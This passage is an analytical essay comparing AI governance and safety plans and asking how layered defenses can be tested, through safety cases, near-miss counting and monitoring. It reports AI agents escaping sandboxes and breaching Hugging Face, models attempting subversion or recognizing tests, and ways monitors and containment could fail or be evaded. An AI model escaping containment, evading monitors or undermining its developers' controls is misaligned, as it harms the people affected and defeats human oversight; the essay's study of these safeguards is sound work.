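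This division gives the paper a research program for the case in which technical safety fails, which Suleyman's technical safety step lacks. But the backup partly depends on technical safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expect capable AI systems to eventually get around defenses that people build, and they write that stronger, AI-based defenses will require safe and aligned AI first. If researchers can't make AI safe, they will also lack some of the best tools for coping with unsafe AI.

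The paper doesn't promise that safety research will succeed in time. If safety stays too difficult, its authors think "extreme governance measures" will be necessary to stop competing developers from cutting corners. They ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than the 20 percent Suleyman suggests as a legal minimum for frontier developers.

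### Seeing inside the companies

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want regulators to have far more information, because governments can't respond to dangers they don't know about. Developers would have to report incidents and register important facts about their frontier systems and training data. The law would protect employees who exposed problems. Regulators would also monitor how companies develop models and use supercomputers.

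Under the paper's plan, outside auditors would get on-site access from the start of a model's development. They could examine the model's internal workings and train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. METR and Redwood's investigators, by contrast, had six days at OpenAI after the breach. Suleyman also calls for audits, but the paper is much more exact about when auditors should arrive and what they should be able to do.

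Access alone won't be enough if officials can't interpret what they find. The authors doubt that governments can quickly build the necessary expertise, so they place the burden of proof on developers. Each developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that its plans keep risk within limits set by governments. Governments would also hire experts to check these arguments and hold companies liable for false claims.

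For exceptionally capable systems, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues say governments should also be ready to license development, restrict AI's autonomy in important social roles, and require security strong enough to resist state hackers. Governments should be able to halt development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections exist. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would need some of the same powers, but they want governments to use them before anyone builds superintelligence, while Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want the powers to exist now and their use to depend on what the systems can do.

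The plan would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research undue bureaucracy, while regulators concentrate on the few most powerful systems. Regulating fewer systems takes fewer inspectors, which helps when inspectors are scarce, but it leaves a gap if developers learn to get dangerous abilities from smaller models.

### Rules that tighten automatically

The most distinctive proposal in the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues is for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones." Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and legislators who wait for certainty may act too late. Under these policies, strict requirements would take effect without a new vote if progress is rapid and relax if it slows.

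People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can support the same rule, because those who expect slow progress will expect its strict requirements to stay dormant for years, and those who expect rapid progress will be glad to have them ready. None of the ten steps appeals to both groups in this way. Suleyman argues for licensing and regulation now, so he has to persuade people who think the danger is remote.

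If-then commitments apply the same logic inside a company. The authors want major AI companies to make them promptly, to cover the period before regulation is complete. They also want independent experts to scrutinize the details. Regulators could then base standards for all companies on the best commitments. This gives a careful company some reason to set a high standard if it expects that its rivals will later have to meet it.

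Any such rule depends on noticing that a model has reached the milestone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. Suppose that strict rules apply once a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If tests bring out only half of a model's real ability, the rules take effect four months late. If they bring out a quarter, the delay is eight months. More generally, where D is the doubling time and f is the share of the ability that tests reveal,

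delay = D × log₂(1/f)

The paper's remedy is a large safety margin. Regulators who feared that tests revealed only a quarter of a model's ability could set the limit at four hours instead of 16. But if the tests were accurate, the rules would begin eight months before they were needed, and companies would complain with some justification. Better tests would let regulators use a smaller margin, so progress on the second set of research problems would make the rules less burdensome.

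A trigger also says only when a safeguard is due. If the dangerous capability arrives and nobody has developed the safeguard, the developer must either stop or break its promise. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, works through this case. Under its scheme, developers pause certain activities when tests find dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. It describes four versions:

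1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires testing, and a pause if dangerous capabilities appear.

A collective agreement reduces a company's fear of losing ground, and that fear helped make Anthropic's old pause pledge hard to keep. A shared auditor makes the promise easier to verify, but its mistakes could affect every company that relies on it. The legal version is the only one that doesn't need a developer's consent. It is probably also the slowest to arrange, so it makes sense to write the law before any model is close to the trigger, when no company yet knows that it will be the first to stop.

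### Whose consensus?

The paper has 25 authors. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Most of the others are computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman are also authors, as are specialists in law and public policy such as Gillian Hadfield and Lan Xue. Four of the authors work at Chinese institutions. Several have ties to the industry, including Jeff Clune, who advises Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who joined the company after the group wrote the manuscript.

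"Consensus" can only mean that these 25 people agreed on one text, not that AI researchers in general agree. The paper reports no survey or vote, and its abstract notes a "lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. People who think extreme risks are negligible had little reason to join the group. Outside the group, Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, oppose licenses to build models.

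Researchers in China, North America, Europe and Israel endorsed strong national powers over AI, including the power to stop it. This suggests that the main ideas aren't peculiar to one country's politics, though none of the signatories could commit a government to anything. A text that so many people will sign may leave out the details that would divide them. The paper names no capability level at which a government should license or halt a system, which is what companies and regulators would argue about most.

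### What the paper leaves out

Three of Suleyman's steps, on company ownership, culture and popular movements, have no real counterpart in the paper, though it offers substitutes for the first two. Suleyman hopes that new forms of ownership will make companies want to behave well. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues instead rely on legal liability, whoever owns the company, for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Suleyman also wants a culture in which developers share their failures, while the paper would make incident reporting compulsory.

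These substitutes have an advantage over the originals because a regulator can enforce a reporting rule but not an attitude. But reporting rules work badly if employees don't notice or care about small warning signs. OpenAI's early warning about the agents' message board never reached the people who needed it, and a legal duty to report to the government would not have fixed that.

The absence of popular movements is more serious. Nearly all of the paper's measures require governments to impose costs on rich and powerful companies, and the authors don't explain what would make governments do so. They end by saying that a responsible path exists "if we have the wisdom to take it." Suleyman gives little detail on how to build a movement, but he does recognize that the program needs one. It is fair for a short scientific article to say what to do and leave the politics to others, but this makes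 the paper less complete as a plan than its authors' word "comprehensive" suggests.

### What to do with extra time

Gladstone AI's plan has the clearest order of any in the comparison. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm and says the State Department commissioned the plan in November 2022, though VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* says work began that October. The authors consulted more than 200 people, including officials in three countries and contacts at frontier AI companies. The title page states that the views are the authors' and not the US government's, so the commission doesn't make the plan official policy.

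Harris, Harris and Beall divide the plan into five "lines of effort." In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain. Officials would use the time gained to train staff, prepare for emergencies and fund safety research. Congress would then establish criminal and civil liability and create a regulatory agency with licensing powers. Finally, the United States would seek to extend these rules through international law, with a new agency to verify that countries followed them.

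Choke points come third on Suleyman's list. Harris, Harris and Beall put a similar measure first and explain what the resulting delay is for. They invoke defense in depth, but they also call the five lines "mutually supporting," and their order exposes a weakness, which is that the later phases depend on the earlier ones. If the early restrictions partly fail, officials have less time for everything that follows.

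They measure delay by "breakout time," the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. As an example, they give a set of rules that would keep breakout time at 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. This is one of the few concrete targets in any of the plans, but it measures how hard a system is to copy, not how much harm it could do.

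The target is also hard to maintain as training gets cheaper. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends would make the same training job 3.5 times cheaper each year. If computing took up all the time, a job that took 18 months on a given budget would take about five months on the same budget a year later. Harris, Harris and Beall expect regulators to revise their thresholds, but on these figures the regulators would have to do so at least once a year.

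Many plans leave an order of this kind unstated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites." The blueprint's audits, safety evaluations and some other requirements depend on things that have to come first. The same criticism applies to the ten steps, which put audits second and the skilled government needed to judge them sixth.

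Amodei also wants more time, but he disagrees with earlier proposals about when to seek it. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Studying them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" and thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

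This argument works well for alignment research but less well for institutions. A government can hire inspectors and draft licensing laws without a dangerous model to examine, and Gladstone's plan would have used the early years to do that. Waiting until models are worth studying also means studying them when they can already do damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### Amodei's three steps

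Two developments led Amodei to call for slower progress. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which he fears could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

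Amodei's first step is for frontier developers to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The last step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in order, but he puts the evaluators first because the other two steps would be hard to verify without them.

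Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. Amodei seems to accept the point. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he defends voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier of AI more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

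Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* compares this proposal with Anthropic's existing policy, which requires more safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. That policy applies to models one at a time. Pacing addresses the possibility that several milestones could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them, which individual triggers don't cover. Elon Musk, who supported Amodei, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do less than Amodei wants, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a company's internal tests.

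Evaluators can confirm that a company does what it promised, but the promises may be too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to assume that careful operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate." If he is right, an accurate report that a company had followed all its rules would still be falsely reassuring. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they want governments, not companies, to set the limit on risk.

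Amodei covers fewer levels than Suleyman and commits one actor to a specific task. His plan includes versions of Suleyman's audits, government, alliances and choke points, the last through restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It gives citizens little to do. Amodei wants more time for public debate, which slower progress would allow, whereas Suleyman expects public pressure to help bring about the slowdown.

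### When rivals won't cooperate

Most of these plans eventually need countries to cooperate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider what would keep the peace if countries don't. They argue that a state which saw a rival about to gain decisive power through AI would try to sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

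The strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, while competitiveness includes more chip manufacturing in the United States. These parts mostly handle different hazards, so they don't back one another up. For example, tracking chips may stop a terrorist group, but it won't stop a major power that makes its own chips.

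This plan specifies most clearly what happens when a layer fails, but its response is also the most dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in their threat-of-sabotage scenario. Deterrence works best when each side can see what the other is doing and both agree on what is forbidden, but progress in AI software can be hard to observe from outside. A government might attack because of a false alarm or learn of a rival's breakthrough too late. Embedded evaluators and incident channels could reduce that danger, so even a strategy built on threats would benefit from some of the cooperative steps in Suleyman's list.

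Suleyman dropped the rivalry between states from Kennan's idea of containment, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put it back at the center. Their plan doesn't need the whole world to act together, so it avoids one of the weakest points in Suleyman's. But it relies on rival governments staying calm and well informed during a race.

### A plan for one developer

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind address only misuse and misalignment in their plan, and don't try to cover society as a whole. They identify two other kinds of risk, mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to handle most mistakes. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people and systems, without any one of them being clearly at fault. They leave these to other kinds of work because a developer can't solve them alone.

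To prevent misuse, a developer would look for dangerous capabilities, protect the model's weights from theft, restrict who can use the riskiest functions and monitor what users do. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that shares their aims, using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't easily check themselves. They then assume this training may have failed, and add monitoring and access controls that should prevent serious harm even if the model is working against them.

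That second assumption makes the plan closer than the ten steps to the nuclear engineers' idea of defense in depth. Either line should be able to stop the same harm. It is less clear whether they would fail separately, particularly if the monitor is also a language model. A company in a hurry may also neglect both at once.

The narrow scope also makes the plan easier to judge. Suleyman calls for an enormous increase in technical safety work, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues list the problems researchers need to solve. Shah and colleagues describe methods that engineers could try and say where research problems remain. But their approach doesn't oblige other developers to use it. By their own account of structural risks, it would not address some serious harms even if every company adopted it perfectly.

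### Which steps survive in Microsoft's code?

Microsoft published its draft code on September 14, 2026. The code applies only to the company's in-house MAI models (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*), so it doesn't cover the OpenAI technology that Microsoft has used for years. Microsoft hadn't yet trained any model on the code. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027 (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026).

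Technical safety is the step that the code preserves best. Models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stay within the scope that people have authorized. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the draft describes models as "subordinate, aligned, and contained." A model should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. Companies that deploy the models can customize them, and users can customize them further, but neither can override the rules on human control or a set of absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons.

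These rules specify how a model should behave but don't physically prevent it from doing otherwise. Training a model to accept shutdown is what Suleyman in January called "asking nicely," unless engineers can also shut it down when it resists. The code therefore still requires the sandboxes and off switches he wanted in 2023.

Microsoft's plan includes a weaker form of auditing than the ten-step list. Microsoft is developing tests of 15 basic behaviors, which it breaks down into smaller features that evaluators can score. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who stops a file transfer, where the model should stop without reversing the work already done. Microsoft produced the sample conversations with one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1, so outside testers would have good reason to write their own. The code also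 bars models from communicating in ways that people can't readily understand, which would make outside audits easier if Microsoft allowed them.

The makers step, in which developers build in controls from the start, fits Microsoft's code of conduct well. The culture and movements steps are only faintly present. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft held focus groups and asked the public for comments, including on where the language is "too loose to evaluate." But consulting people does not give them power to hold the company to account. Microsoft cites recent hacking by AI agents as a reason to act, whereas Suleyman's culture step asks developers to be open about their own failures.

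Press accounts of the draft do not mention new forms of company ownership, chip restrictions, government licenses or treaties. Suleyman called the release "a warning shot" and said that AI laboratories should start coordinating on safety, but this was an appeal to other companies, not a rule in the code. Coherence appears on a small scale, in the ranking that determines whose instructions a model follows. InfoCom reports that Microsoft expects many of the 15 behaviors to be in tension with one another.

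One business decision goes beyond the behavior of individual models. Microsoft says it will accept less general, less autonomous or less capable AI if that is necessary to keep control. In the book, Suleyman hoped that new forms of ownership would let companies make such sacrifices. Microsoft, an ordinary shareholder-owned company, is promising to make one voluntarily, and it could change its mind if rivals' more capable systems drew customers away.

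A manual for training models is the wrong place for a treaty or a popular movement, so it would be unfair to treat the missing steps as a retreat. But the code does show how much of the program Suleyman's company can carry out alone. The company can write the technical rules, test them and accept some commercial cost, but it depends on people in the outer circles of his plan for licenses, treaties and limits on its competitors.

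## Can such a list be tested or falsified?

A plan is neither true nor false, so nobody can refute Suleyman's ten steps as a whole. But people who recommend a layered plan usually believe some things about the world that could turn out to be wrong. Four such claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer fails alone | One measure that withstands every serious attack | Only within set limits |
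| Each layer reduces risk | As much harm with the layer as without it | Yes for technical safeguards, rarely for treaties |
| Layers work better together | A combination that stops no more than its best member | Yes for technical safeguards |
| The whole is enough | A catastrophe with every layer in place | Not safely |

The claim that each layer fails alone is easier to prove than to refute. One successful attack proves that a filter can fail, but no number of failed attacks proves that it can't. The philosopher Karl Popper noted the same asymmetry in all claims that something exists. Adding a time limit makes the claim easier to refute. For example, several good teams could refute "A skilled team will get past this filter within 1,000 hours" by trying and failing.

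Engineers can test whether a layer reduces risk by switching it off in a closed test and comparing the results with and without it. They may find that the layer has no effect, or that it increases risk in one of the ways Sagan described. Diplomats can't test a treaty this way, because they can't observe the same world without it.

The claim that layers work better together can mean that a combination stops more attacks than any single layer or, more ambitiously, that the layers fail independently. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on a filter and a monitor, and 100 get past each of them. If 40 get past both, the pair is better than either alone, which supports the modest version. But if the failures were independent, only about 10 would have got past both, so the layers share some weaknesses. Testing every combination of three safeguards takes eight setups, while ten steps would take 1,024.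 Some steps also can't be tested this way, because no government can switch its country's culture on and off.

Suleyman doesn't claim that his ten steps together would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophe with all ten in place would refute that claim, but its defenders could still deny that all ten had really been in place.

### Blaming a missing layer

If AI caused a disaster despite audits, licenses and a treaty, a defender of layering could say that the auditors had too little access, or that too few countries had signed. Suleyman's ten steps are so broad that at least one will always look incomplete afterward.

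This excuse is part of the list itself, because the tenth step requires the other nine to leave no gaps. Any disaster then proves that there was a gap, so the program was not fully carried out. If a gap just means a route by which disaster can happen, "a program without gaps prevents disaster" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about audits or treaties.

Periods without incidents are just as easy to explain. A defender can credit whatever layers exist, while someone who thinks the danger was always small can take the lack of incidents as proof. Skeptics can also explain away failures by calling any accident short of a catastrophe a normal part of adopting a new technology.

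Popper objected to theories like this in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) because he thought that a scientific theory has to rule something out. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory could explain both by feelings of inferiority, which made one man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

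Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, thought this too strict as a rule for giving up theories. Scientists often keep the core of a promising theory when an observation contradicts it and change a surrounding assumption instead. In Lakatos's view, this is reasonable if the change leads to new predictions and some of them come true. A research program degenerates when its supporters only explain away one failure after another. By this standard, adding a layer after an accident is fine as long as its supporters say in advance what it will catch.

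OpenAI's monitoring has faced an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI's engineers expanded the system already knowing what the agents had done.

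The escape in September was a new case that nobody had staged. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This supports the claim that OpenAI could detect an escape quickly. If California is right that the run continued for two hours, the incident is also evidence against the claim that OpenAI could stop one quickly.

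Critics can also guard against after-the-fact explanations by naming the missing layers before anything goes wrong. In 2023, Ee and colleagues compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made that July with cybersecurity frameworks. They found gaps in the companies' risk culture, pre-release reviews, and post-release monitoring and incident response. Three years later, OpenAI's incident response was slow. This matches their findings only loosely, since the July 2026 breach happened during testing and almost any company could improve its incident response. Still, identifying the gap in 2023 is better evidence than identifying it in August 2026, after the breach.

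### The argument over Swiss cheese

Safety researchers have had a similar dispute about James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Reason himself reviewed the criticisms with Hollnagel and Paries in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* (2006), a report for the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL. Critics had complained that the model doesn't specify what the holes are in a real system, why they are there or how they line up. After any accident, an investigator can draw some slices and put a hole in each. The drawing also makes protections look separate and fixed, although real ones can support or weaken one another.

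Reason and his co-authors largely accepted that the model is too general for detailed analysis. They saw it as a way to explain to people how a well-defended system can still break down.

Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) defend the model in *Good and bad reasons*. They trace how Reason developed it over about ten years with help from the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, and argue that some critics attack a simplified drawing and ignore the theory behind it. They think the model is still relevant because it directs attention to the whole organization and because high-risk industries keep using it, but they also want researchers to keep looking for alternatives.

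This is a good defense of a teaching aid. A picture can help a hospital or an airline think about its weak points without predicting anything. But people who defend the model this way can't also cite it as evidence that more layers will make AI safer. For that, they would have to say what each slice stands for and measure how often a hazard gets through each one and how often it gets through several at once. The last two are the quantities p and β in the beta-factor model, and the Swiss cheese model doesn't give a value for either.

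### Why quiet years prove little

The most obvious test of a layered plan is to adopt it and see whether a catastrophe happens. Unfortunately, it takes far too long. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a quiet record, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

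e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit after three years without a catastrophe is about one catastrophe a year. The record rules out only higher rates, which hardly anybody believed in. Ruling out a rate above one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

Comparing two rates is no easier. Suppose a program halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be a huge achievement. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 97 percent with the program and 94 percent without it. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the program worked should be about 51 percent confident after three such years.

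The real situation is worse, because the rule assumes a constant rate. AI systems are improving so quickly that a quiet 2024 is weak evidence about the danger in 2027. For some of the catastrophes that people fear most, even one failure would be unacceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the same problem in aviation. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, they can give it about a 50–50 chance of running for another n. Showing by testing alone that it meets the regulators' standard would take about 115,000 years of operation without failure.

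Aircraft engineers get around this by examining how a system works and how it was built. If this makes them 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, they can use n hours without failure to support a prediction of about 10n more. They then put a few aircraft into service and use each safe year to justify flying more the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet understand machine learning systems well enough to do this. They prefer to put little trust in the AI and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. Engineers can examine and test each guard, although some guards, such as those that must recognize other cars on a road, need AI too.

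### How nuclear engineers and epidemiologists test layers

Nuclear regulators have also disagreed about what defense in depth is for. Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues (1999), in *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation*, distinguish two views. A structuralist asks what would happen if a barrier failed, and requires another behind it regardless of the calculated risk. A rationalist calculates where the risk and uncertainty are greatest, and adds protection until both are acceptably low.

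An inspector can check whether a plant meets a structuralist rule, but the rule provides no way to show that a barrier is unnecessary. A rationalist has to give numbers, which can be wrong. Sorensen and his co-authors suggested a compromise that uses a structuralist approach to require broad kinds of protection and rationalist methods to decide the details within each kind. The ten-step list is entirely structuralist. Suleyman gives no risk estimate for any step, so nobody can calculate whether seven steps would be enough or whether audits need more money than treaties.

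Rationalists rely on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one occurs, and multiply by the chance that each protection fails given what has already gone wrong. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose agents in training tried to leave their sandbox 200 times a year, the sandbox failed on 2 percent of those attempts, and the monitor missed 10 percent of the escapes. The developer should then expect 200 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.4, undetected escapes a year. These inputs are invented, but a developer could estimate real ones from its logs and tests. It would have to measure the monitor's miss rate on actual or simulated escapes, because an agent that can get out of a sandbox may also be good at hiding.

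The method has a mixed record. The first large American study, in 1975, found that small coolant leaks and human error contributed a lot to the risk, when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak and operator error. But an official review in 1978 had concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Estimates for AI would be even less certain, because the list of ways to fail is less complete and the systems change every few months.

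Near misses provide data without a disaster. When something goes wrong at an American reactor, NRC analysts estimate the chance that it would have damaged the core, given the protections still working. They class an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. An engineer could make the same kind of estimate for the Goldsboro bomb, which had one working safety mechanism left.

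Airlines work in a similar way, with prompt reporting and investigation of every incident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the planes keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

This method transfers well to AI. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI's staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added more monitoring before restoring limited access. Zvi Mowshowitz wants companies to go further and count a model's attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he notes that OpenAI's recent guidelines omit this idea.

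Counting attempts would also make the rule of three more useful. If a sandbox stopped all 50 attempts, the company could conclude that the sandbox probably fails on fewer than 6 percent of attempts like those. But the count includes only the attempts that somebody noticed, so a company with a poor monitor may look safer than one with a good monitor. Companies that fear bad publicity also have a reason to classify fewer events as attempts.

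Epidemiologists had to separate the effects of many layers during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments introduced several measures within weeks. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) compared 41 countries that had introduced different measures on different dates. It estimated that closing schools and universities reduced transmission by about 38 percent, and that limiting gatherings to ten people or fewer reduced it by about 42 percent. Adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures reduced it by an estimated further 13 percent, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

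That last estimate shows that the value of a layer depends on which others are already in place. A stay-at-home order might have had a large effect on its own, but it added less once schools and many businesses had closed. Brauner and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at nearly the same time.

AI policy has some of the variation that this method needs. American states have passed different AI laws, so researchers could compare trends in common harms, such as fraud or fake intimate images, across states. The method would work much worse for catastrophes, because there are too few of them and because a handful of developers supply the same models everywhere. A law in California may therefore change what people in Texas use.

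The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the same deadline. If incidents then decline, nobody will be able to tell which of the two measures helped. Staggered starts would have made it easier to find out, but it is hard to justify delaying an inexpensive and probably useful safeguard for an experiment.

### Safety cases

A safety case, the structured argument that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would require from developers, combines these methods in one document. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for frontier AI is still "nascent."

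Bloomfield and Rushby explain the structure. One main claim is at the top, for example that a training run won't cause serious harm outside the company. Narrower claims support it, such as that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that the monitor detects at least 95 percent of escapes, and that someone can stop the run within ten minutes. Each of these rests on evidence or on even narrower claims.

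This structure makes it harder to blame a missing layer later, because the developer has to write down which layers are in place and how well each one works. A critic can then attack a specific claim. If testers find a route from the sandbox to the internet, the claim about the sandbox is false, even if no harm follows. A critic can also attack the reasoning by describing a way for harm to occur even if every narrower claim is true. An agent might persuade an employee to carry something out of the sandbox.

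Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, has proposed claims of this kind. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Developers should be able to claim confidently that:

1. Training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
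2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developers would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about tests is harder to refute, because tests can "suggest" something that later proves false. Developers can check how well they detect subversion by having a separate team plant examples and counting how many they find. They should do this early, since seeing no attempts is weak evidence if they would probably have missed them.

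OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behavior as they become more capable.

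The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Some of the rules would require the company to look for evidence against its own argument. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report" in which a member of another team looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.

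Other rules specify what happens when a claim fails. Bu reports that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone found a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company would start its plan for pausing all affected runs. Popper wanted scientists to decide in advance which results would make them give up a theory, and these rules require much the same of a developer.

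The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognize that they are being tested, and blocking a run if the rate crosses a threshold. Such a threshold is a real test only if the company sets it before seeing the results. Because the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, they may share its assumptions and its wish to keep up with competitors.

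In November OpenAI extended the approach to later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. This tests the containment layer directly, but only against the kinds of attack those models try.

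Critics quoted in the LessWrong post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* worry that asking people to build a safety case encourages motivated reasoning, in which they look for evidence that supports the answer they want. A dissent report should help, but much depends on whether the dissenter can annoy the training team without repercussions.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, raises the problem of failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. The rule of three implies that if a developer sees no failure in 1,000 tests, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or around 3,000 failures in a million uses.

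Mowshowitz doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, although he thinks it would leave the company "miles ahead" of current practice. One of his worries is that a list of known risks can't cover the ones nobody has thought of. Testing won't remove that worry, but a company that regularly finds failures outside its list has good evidence that the list is too short, and it could publish how often this happens.

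### Three steps rewritten as claims

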